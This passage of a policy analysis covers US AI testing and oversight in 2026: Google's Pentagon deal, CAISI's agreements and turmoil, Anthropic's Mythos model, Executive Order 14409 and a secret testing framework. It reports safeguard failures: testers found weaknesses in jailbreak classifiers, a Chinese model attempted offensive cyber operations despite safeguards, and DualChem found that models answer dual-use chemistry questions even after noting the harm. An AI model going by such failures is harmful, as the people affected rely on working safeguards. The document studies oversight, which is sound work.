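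Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered in a memo the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days and that staying engaged would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. He also pointed out that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems. That suggests a refusal by Google would prevent little, but also that the Pentagon would lose little by accepting firmer limits.

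Many employees learned of the deal from the news. Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, says that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes sending Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, a 25-page proposal he had written with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and by Turner's account nothing came of it. Quartz, however, reports that managers told staff at a January meeting to expect more Pentagon agreements. Both accounts could be true if the managers at that meeting meant unclassified work.

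Google staff had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, attributed this to layoffs and said the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees once used to organise. Google's rivals had already signed, and the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from the defence industry for refusing. That may have made refusal look too risky. If so, the Anthropic dispute affected another company's commitments. But Google has not given this as a reason, and its return to military work started years earlier.

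Internal review could still stop some projects. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm programme, officially because it lacked resources. According to Tom's Hardware, internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

Some opponents of the deal left Google. Turner resigned in June, and *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned the same month. Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August, but Turner says no public information ties Dean's departure to the deal. These losses may weaken Google's safety research, though a few resignations from a large laboratory would not necessarily slow its work with outside testers.

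### Whether Google broke a promise

Turner says Google DeepMind broke its founding promise. People had joined the lab partly because of what it said it would not do, and Liguori said she had lost faith in Google "being true to its stated ethical values". A promise not to build weapons matters most when weapons work becomes attractive, so dropping it because of competition defeats much of its purpose.

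The opposing view is that a company may change its mind if it does so openly and for good reason. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Military.com that it would be "beyond naive" to assume that America's adversaries were not pushing ahead with military AI. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) quotes him as calling restraint "absolutely irresponsible". Chell sells military drones, but that does not make his argument wrong. When Google set its policy in 2018, it could not anticipate what general-purpose models would do for armies, and few people would want a company to keep a rule that had become dangerous to its country.

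This defence is stronger for the 2025 revision than for the 2026 agreement. Google revised its principles publicly and gave a reason 14 months before it signed the classified deal, so employees and customers had time to react. It then negotiated that deal without telling most of its staff, and it has not published the terms. A company that claims the right to revise its commitments openly should at least say what has replaced them.

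The 2018 principles lasted more than six years, so they had some force. They seem to have held while employees could make it hard for management to break them, and the revision came after employees had lost much of that power. A company that wanted its commitment to last longer could set a notice period, say in advance which conditions would justify a change, or write the limit into a contract. Turner proposed a contractual limit, but it would have needed the Pentagon's agreement, and the Pentagon had already refused Anthropic's version.

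### The testing agreement with CAISI

Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, within weeks after the military deal. On 1 May the Pentagon had named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Microsoft and xAI, which signed with CAISI in the same round, were also cleared for those networks.

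A few companies build most of the leading models, so the same names would probably appear on both lists whether or not the government offered military work and testing as a package. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, before the Pentagon awarded its large AI contracts, and Amazon and Nvidia gained access to the classified networks without joining CAISI's May round.

The clauses that Transformer and The Decoder quoted do not mention CAISI, nor do the parts of Walker's memo that the Financial Times published. An unpublished clause could connect the two agreements, but their dates alone do not show that one led to the other. Google accepted looser limits on military use and more government testing in the same spring, so a company that loosens those limits for the Pentagon does not necessarily accept less testing.

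## The US testing centre during the dispute

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was reportedly already testing Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, when Google DeepMind signed its agreement with the centre. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported the tests on 21 April 2026, while the government was still fighting Anthropic in two courts.

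### Whether tests of Anthropic's models continued

The April report does not show whether testing continued without a break. President Trump banned federal use of Anthropic's technology on 27 February, and Judge Lin blocked the ban on 26 March, so by April the ban no longer restricted the centre. It remains unclear what the centre's evaluators did in the four weeks between, when other Commerce offices were removing Anthropic's products from their systems.

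From April onwards there is more evidence of contact. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department on what Mythos could do. In June, after the department had imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, CAISI's director discussed restoring access with senior Anthropic executives, according to a Politico report relayed by Financial Express. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to "scale up our government collaboration", Fortune (2026) reported. The company had a strong reason to sound cooperative after its products were blocked, so the promise is weak evidence about how well the earlier testing had gone.

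Anthropic also does not seem to have used access to Mythos to reward its friends and punish its opponents in the dispute. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency with no part in the contract talks, was not among the 40 or more organisations that had it.

It is less clear whether the testing stayed as thorough. In 2025 Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to block jailbreaks, and government testers found weaknesses in them both before and after deployment. The press reports from spring 2026 establish only that CAISI had some access to Mythos, not how long it had the model or whether Anthropic was still giving government testers unfinished safeguards to test.

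The National Nuclear Security Administration, by contrast, did stop some work, sending Anthropic stop-work orders in early March. Neither of Lin's rulings required the agency to resume, and it is unclear whether it has. Anthropic can keep running the classifier it built with the agency, but it would need the agency to update the underlying list of warning signs or to check whether a new model reveals secret information. Anthropic's models became much more capable in 2026, so a pause in nuclear testing would matter more than it would have a year earlier.

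### The agreements of May 2026

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May, let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST did not mention such versions when it announced the first agreements in 2024. The new announcement does not commit any of the three companies to supplying them every time.

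The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators with clearances can use secret knowledge to judge a model's answers, as the nuclear agency did with Claude. Staff from other parts of the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. This gives a small centre expertise it could not afford to hire, but weaknesses in a developer's models may become known well beyond the Commerce Department. NIST did not list the agencies involved, and a company in Anthropic's position would want to know whether the Pentagon was one of them.

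Meanwhile, CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk identified as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. NIST said the changes reflected directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST now lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the work.

The announcement gives neither the new terms nor the date of the renegotiation, and the date matters for judging the effect of the dispute. If Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed on the new terms in March or April, one part of the government was making a deal with the company while another was calling it a potential saboteur. If they agreed in 2025, the renegotiation has no bearing on the dispute.

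Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. That site did not give the details of the arrangement, according to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, and the three companies did not respond to requests for comment. Deleting the page did not itself cancel the agreements, but they are voluntary and the announcement was the main public record of what the companies had promised, so its removal made it harder to hold either side to the terms.

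### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre. He lasted four days, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China. Financial Express, citing the Washington Post, reported that the administration demanded Burns's resignation after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

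The Commerce Department has not confirmed this. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. She also reports that the department picked his replacement while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. The department has not publicly given a reason for the change.

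The Post's explanation is more convincing. The Commerce Department presumably knew where Burns had worked, since that experience was his main qualification, so it is unlikely to have decided on its own to drop him days later because of his old employer. Someone at the White House who had only just heard of the appointment would be more likely to object for that reason. The reported objection also concerned only Anthropic, although Burns had worked at OpenAI too and the centre tests both companies' models. Of all the changes at CAISI in 2026, this one is the most closely linked to the dispute, though the evidence for the motive comes from unnamed sources.

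There is a reasonable case for keeping such people out, since a former employee may still own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. Critics were already making a similar complaint about the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) was published days before Burns lost the job. It reports that the White House hired people with ties to a nonprofit that a major investor in Anthropic had funded, and that they later pushed for policies Anthropic supported.

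Governments usually handle conflicts of interest by making new officials sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer. That works less well for the head of a centre that tests only a handful of companies, because a director who cannot work on Anthropic's models would miss a large part of the job. Refusing to hire from the developers would be worse, since few people elsewhere have experience of testing frontier models. After April, an Anthropic engineer thinking of joining the centre would also have to consider that the White House might end the appointment within a week.

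The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation, and an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. But the department had announced Fall in April as the "next Director", and its statement to Mitchell did not mention a time limit.

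NDTV noted that the administration had not disclosed why Fall left. In his letter, Khanna cited press reports that the White House had ousted both men. In Fall's case, the department has confirmed only that he resigned, and there is no good evidence connecting his resignation to Anthropic.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has led the centre as acting director since then. He also runs NIST, where he had been director for less than three weeks when Fall resigned. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks", but the Associated Press reported that it had not done so by 8 November.

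### The pause in published evaluations

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order gives the National Security Agency a leading part in judging models' cyber capabilities. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

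The pause was not limited to one company, so the Anthropic dispute is a poor explanation for it. According to the Journal, the pause came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed public report on a model's hacking skills could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. Bureaucratic rivalry may also have played a part. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

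The security argument against publishing is weaker for Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can test these models themselves and a warning helps businesses decide whether to use them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible. He praised the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which he said had helped American firms avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

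The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. By August, the centre had reportedly dropped such findings from its latest evaluations. A finding that a model censors its answers seems unlikely to help an attacker. That month, Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain the omission, the deleted announcement, the departures of both directors and the wider pause.

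The centre's halt on publishing research, which the Associated Press reported in November, was not complete. In July, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Khanna's letter quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. The centre could therefore still publish a cyber evaluation a month after the reported instruction, at least for a Chinese model assessed jointly with UK AISI.

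### A small budget and a chemistry benchmark

The centre's $10 million for fiscal 2026 came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, within a total NIST budget of $1.85 billion, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, 2026). The signatories, which included universities, software companies and AI safety groups, asked House appropriators for more money.

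The shortage began before the break with Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had already told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said it needed close to $100 million a year. In June, OpenAI also called for a stronger centre.

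A centre this small can do more with a partner, and in February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Their first joint product was DualChem, which Scale released in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon, whereas older tests mostly asked for something plainly harmful. DualChem is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice.

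Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgments of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

Answering is often the right choice, because most people who ask about chemical synthesis have ordinary reasons. More worryingly, the researchers found no link between a model's answers and the balance of risk and benefit. They had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low. If this result holds up, the models' safeguards are failing to distinguish those requests from safer or more useful ones. The test does not show whether a novice could use the answers to make a chemical, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

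Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Scale also sells testing services to both companies and governments, so it has a commercial interest in the government relying on its benchmarks. The government, however, chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that officials should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The centre has so few staff that it may struggle to analyse the results of every new test properly.

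### The new name and the White House

By the time Scale released DualChem, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had begun calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, and his officials adopted the term. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses it as a title. The new name does not appear to have changed what the centre does.

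The informal reporting line to the White House, which two former officials described to the Associated Press, would matter much more. The AP article does not identify the office involved, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

The centre's staff may answer to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists Emil Michael among the group's other leaders. Michael negotiated for the Pentagon and wrote its memorandum against Anthropic. If the centre's staff do answer to this group, he would help oversee the people who hold Anthropic's unreleased models and lists of known weaknesses.

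Anthropic would have reason to worry even if the office turns out to be a different one, because any White House office works for Trump, who took a side in the dispute when he ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. In June, the center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued more broadly that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI.

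Others see an opportunity for a centre that was losing influence. The executive order gave much of the new testing work to other agencies. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. Direct access to the president's staff gives evaluators a better chance of getting a dangerous release delayed than they would have if their reports stayed inside a standards agency, and it may also make it easier to borrow experts and get clearances.

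The centre is less certain to benefit from more money, because Congress sets its budget and the White House can only ask for an increase. In November the allocation was still $10 million.

So far, more evidence supports the fear of political interference. According to press reports, the White House had already removed one director over his former employer and stopped the centre from publishing. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but the pause in publication would make such a change hard to detect. A developer that receives the centre's findings about its own model might notice an altered result, but it would have little reason to complain if officials had softened the result in its favour. An informal reporting line may also leave no record of who asked for a change.

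### Bills to put the centre into law

The executive branch created the centre, and Congress has never formally authorised it. This leaves the administration free to rename, move or close it. Several bills with support from both parties would give it a legal basis.

On 26 February 2026, the day before the president's order, senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to authorise the centre and set up places to test AI at the national laboratories (Office of Senator Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). It was the first of the 2026 bills. MeriTalk noted that a Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024, so the campaign for a statute cannot have started as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

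In the House, Obernolte sponsored a bill that would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, a week after it was introduced.

The committee supported the centre but disagreed about its size. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is twice the current budget but far below Britain's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican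 chairman, also wanted more money but was wary of endangering the bill. FedScoop reported that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for three years. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money in each case.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, and a larger budget would let it rely less on partners such as Scale. Neither would have kept Burns in his job or stopped Cairncross from pausing the reports. To prevent similar interference, Congress would need to add specific protections, such as a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish findings unless an official gives a written security reason for withholding them. Unless passed, these bills, like the defence bills, will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027.

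## Mythos Preview and the executive order on testing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, about five weeks after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, "including some in every major operating system and web browser", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Agencies that gave up Claude in March could switch to another company's chatbot without losing much. Because they use those operating systems and browsers, however, giving up Mythos meant leaving flaws in their own systems for others to find.

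Anthropic also limited access to Mythos, offering it to selected organisations rather than the public so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Agencies that also wanted access had to ask Anthropic, which the Pentagon was still calling a supply-chain risk.

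### Which agencies got access

Anthropic told the government what Mythos could do before releasing the model to anyone outside the company. NDTV Profit's *White House Works To Give US Agencies Access To Anthropic Mythos AI* cites an anonymous company official who said the briefings covered attack and defence and included staff from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and CAISI. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports a similar account from Anthropic. If these accounts are accurate, the contract dispute did not stop the company from warning civilian testers about its most dangerous model.

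Using the model was harder to arrange. Agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use it. On 14 April the office's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told officials at the cabinet departments, including the Pentagon, by email that his office was setting up protections for a possible "modified version". The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI* reports that he did not promise access or give a date. The Treasury wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in its own software.

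Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes two unnamed administration officials. One said that every agency "except War" wanted Anthropic's tools, and that an energy department worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid had no reason to care about the Pentagon's contract terms. The other accused the company of using "fear tactics" to find allies in government, but said that the government had a duty to evaluate every model.

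The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, had Mythos by 19 April, according to two unnamed sources cited by Axios. One of them said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Reuters said in *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. The New York Times later reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved the NSA's arrangement with Anthropic. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report in *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos also ran on older chips.

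The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so its use of Mythos undercut the Pentagon's position in court. The military could justify still using older Claude models in the spring because it had six months to replace them. Adopting a new model from the same supplier is much harder to reconcile with phasing that supplier out.

The White House had started looking for a way around the problem. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Amodei on 17 April, and both sides called the meeting productive. By the end of the month officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the supply-chain designation, unnamed sources told Axios. Hegseth had not softened. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that he told Congress on 30 April that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic".

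The same article quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University and whose argument fits the events of April well. She argued that when the government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiated the contract in effect sets policy for the whole administration, and other agencies then seek exceptions because they do not want to be bound by its "failed negotiation".

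The dispute may still have slowed civilian agencies' adoption of Mythos. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May about defending against models like Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a month later, agency technology leaders still lacked clear direction from the White House on how to get and use the model. Officials might have hesitated over such a powerful hacking tool from any supplier, so the dispute may not explain all of the delay.

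### The White House objects to a wider release

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it disagreed with the company's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, for a total of around 120. The Wall Street Journal first reported the disagreement, and Bloomberg confirmed it with an unnamed official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House's reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied on the record that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government. By early June Anthropic had expanded the programme.

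The security reason is sensible, since each new user is another place the model could leak from. If officials also worried about computing power, they were probably thinking as a customer whose own service might slow down. The White House had no formal process for raising the objection and no published standard for judging it. Five weeks later, Trump signed an order that gave the government a regular role in choosing who gets such models first.

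### The draft Trump would not sign

The order took several attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring, and that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. Later drafts were voluntary but gave the government 90 days of access to each model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, and people in the industry lobbied against the language. On 21 May Trump abandoned a planned signing.

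Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, with a review of "up to" 30 days instead of 90. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations for a release without losing time. He also wrote that the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. That limit comes from Sacks's account of the discussions and is not in the order.

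Mythos Preview explains the executive order better than the contract dispute does, because the order covers every developer and deals with hacking, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about surveillance and weapons. Industry lobbying explains why the order became weaker.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the testing rules. It required the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director) to build a process within 60 days. They had to consult the head of NIST, among others. The order does not mention CAISI, NIST's own testing centre.

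The agencies' first job was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and to set a threshold on those tests. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and "other representatives of the Department of War, as appropriate". That last phrase means the Pentagon officials who fought Anthropic over its contract could advise on whether the company's next model is covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but do not have to.

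The second job was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The wording is permissive. Developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give it access to a covered model, and work with it to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Government access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so a developer that offered ten days would still comply with the text. The period comes before the first release to outside partners, which may be well before the public release. For Mythos Preview, the access period would have fallen before Project Glasswing began.

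Access is subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Insider-risk rules protect against government staff who might steal or leak a model. The word "use" matters more for a company in Anthropic's position, because it leaves room for another usage restriction, one that lets the NSA test the model but not use it in an operation. If the NSA ran its own copy on a classified network, the developer would be no better able to enforce that restriction than Anthropic was with Claude Gov.

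Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NSA therefore cannot use Section 3 to forbid a release, whatever it finds. But this limit applies only to Section 3 and does not remove any power the government has under other laws.

### A model's path through the process

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January 2027 and finds that it breaks into test networks far more often than its predecessor. The dates below follow the order's text, except for the three weeks for the NSA's decision, which are a guess because the order sets no deadline for it. The unpublished framework may contain further steps.

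| Date (2027) | Step | Where the developer can decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer asks the government whether the model is covered | It can choose not to ask |
| 22 February | The NSA's director designates the model | It cannot veto the designation, but can ignore it |
| 1 March | Government testers get access | It can refuse, or offer less than 30 days |
| During March | The developer and officials select trusted partners | It can pick its partners alone |
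| 31 March | The partners get the model | |
| 3 May | The developer releases the model to the public | |

Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks wrote that the lawyers who draft executive orders told him the 30 days are calendar days. The partners would have to wait until 12 April if the 30 days were business days, and until 30 May under the 90-day draft.

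A month is probably enough to measure how well a model attacks computers, but it leaves little time to improve the safeguards. UK AISI's work on the biological safeguards for GPT-5 took about three months. If the NSA found a serious jailbreak on 25 March, the developer would have six days to fix it before the partners got the model. The developer could postpone the release, but the order does not require it to.

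The easiest way for a developer to decline to take part is not to ask whether its model is covered. The threshold is secret, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out to clients. A company that didn't ask could truthfully say that nobody had told it the model was covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusals by major developers among the possible gaps in the order's coverage.

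The order sets no penalty for declining at any stage. But Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out to face pressure if their competitors take part, because voluntary schemes with many members tend to become the standard everyone has to meet. A developer that wants federal contracts would also consider how the government would view a refusal. Developers learned from the June export controls on Anthropic's models that the government can restrict a model without a licensing scheme.

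A company already out of favour would be hurt most. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Officials could object to a disfavoured developer's partners one at a time, and without published criteria the developer would struggle to show that officials had treated it differently. Taking part has drawbacks too. The Congressional Research Service expects probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results, and warns that a government store of such details would attract spies and thieves.

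### Gold Eagle

Trump also ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities by early July, with help from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House launched it that month as Gold Eagle. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws so that companies and agencies do not duplicate or disrupt each other's work. It also checks that reported flaws are real and decides which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

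Mythos made this urgent because it finds flaws faster than people can verify, disclose and patch them, a bottleneck described in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse may lack the money to do much about it, since the Treasury did not specifically request funds for it in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

CAISI's absence from Gold Eagle is understandable. CAISI tests models, while a clearinghouse repairs the software that models attack, and CISA has much more experience with such repairs. But CAISI may miss useful evidence. A record of which flaws AI models found in real software, and how quickly, would help its evaluators check whether their tests are realistic.

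### The framework nobody may read

By July the national cyber director's office had sent a draft of the testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026). The White House apparently chose to let Anthropic help write the testing rules while the company was fighting two lawsuits against the government.

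On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through it with the participating companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are voluntary and deal with hacking.

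Critics with very different politics objected. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, saw a "de facto licensing regime" in the making, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". By 3 September, federal agencies had been sued over the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House was still withholding the framework.

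The administration has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a much weaker one to hide the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing how many days the NSA has to answer a developer or who hears an appeal, while a developer that the government treats unfairly needs a public rule to cite.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, may also get involved. Its leader, Jay Clayton, also oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. It is unclear whether the group has any say over which models are covered or who counts as a trusted partner. If it does, Anthropic will be asking a group that includes Emil Michael to approve its release plans.

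### Whether security agencies should run the tests

Government testers can bring resources that no company has. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The NSA probably has more of these resources for hacking than any other agency. Its staff know how real operations work and can judge whether a model's attack would succeed against a defended network or only in a laboratory. They also know which flaws foreign governments are already exploiting.

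Secret tests also have advantages. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models on the questions, as it does with DualChem.

These points support testing by people with clearances, but they do not show that the NSA should be in charge. CAISI's May agreements already allow for classified tests, and it can borrow specialists from other agencies. OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put oversight under a civilian-led framework.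 However, CAISI could not do the NSA's part of the work on its current budget.

Hickok's main objection is that nobody outside can check the results. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, any role. Even a developer may not learn how its own model performed if its staff lack clearances. A mistaken decision to designate a model, or not to, could then go uncorrected for a long time.

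The NSA is also a customer. It was using Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' sources, and one person familiar with the intelligence agencies' thinking told Nextgov/FCW that the agencies wanted AI both to secure their code and "to find network vulnerabilities". An agency that breaks into foreign networks benefits from unpatched flaws. A month of exclusive access to a model that finds them is valuable to it for reasons unrelated to safety, and it may not want other organisations to get the model soon and start patching.

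Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. This gave the agencies another reason to want the models quickly. The NSA must now help decide how dangerous a model is while under instructions to get that model to its staff.

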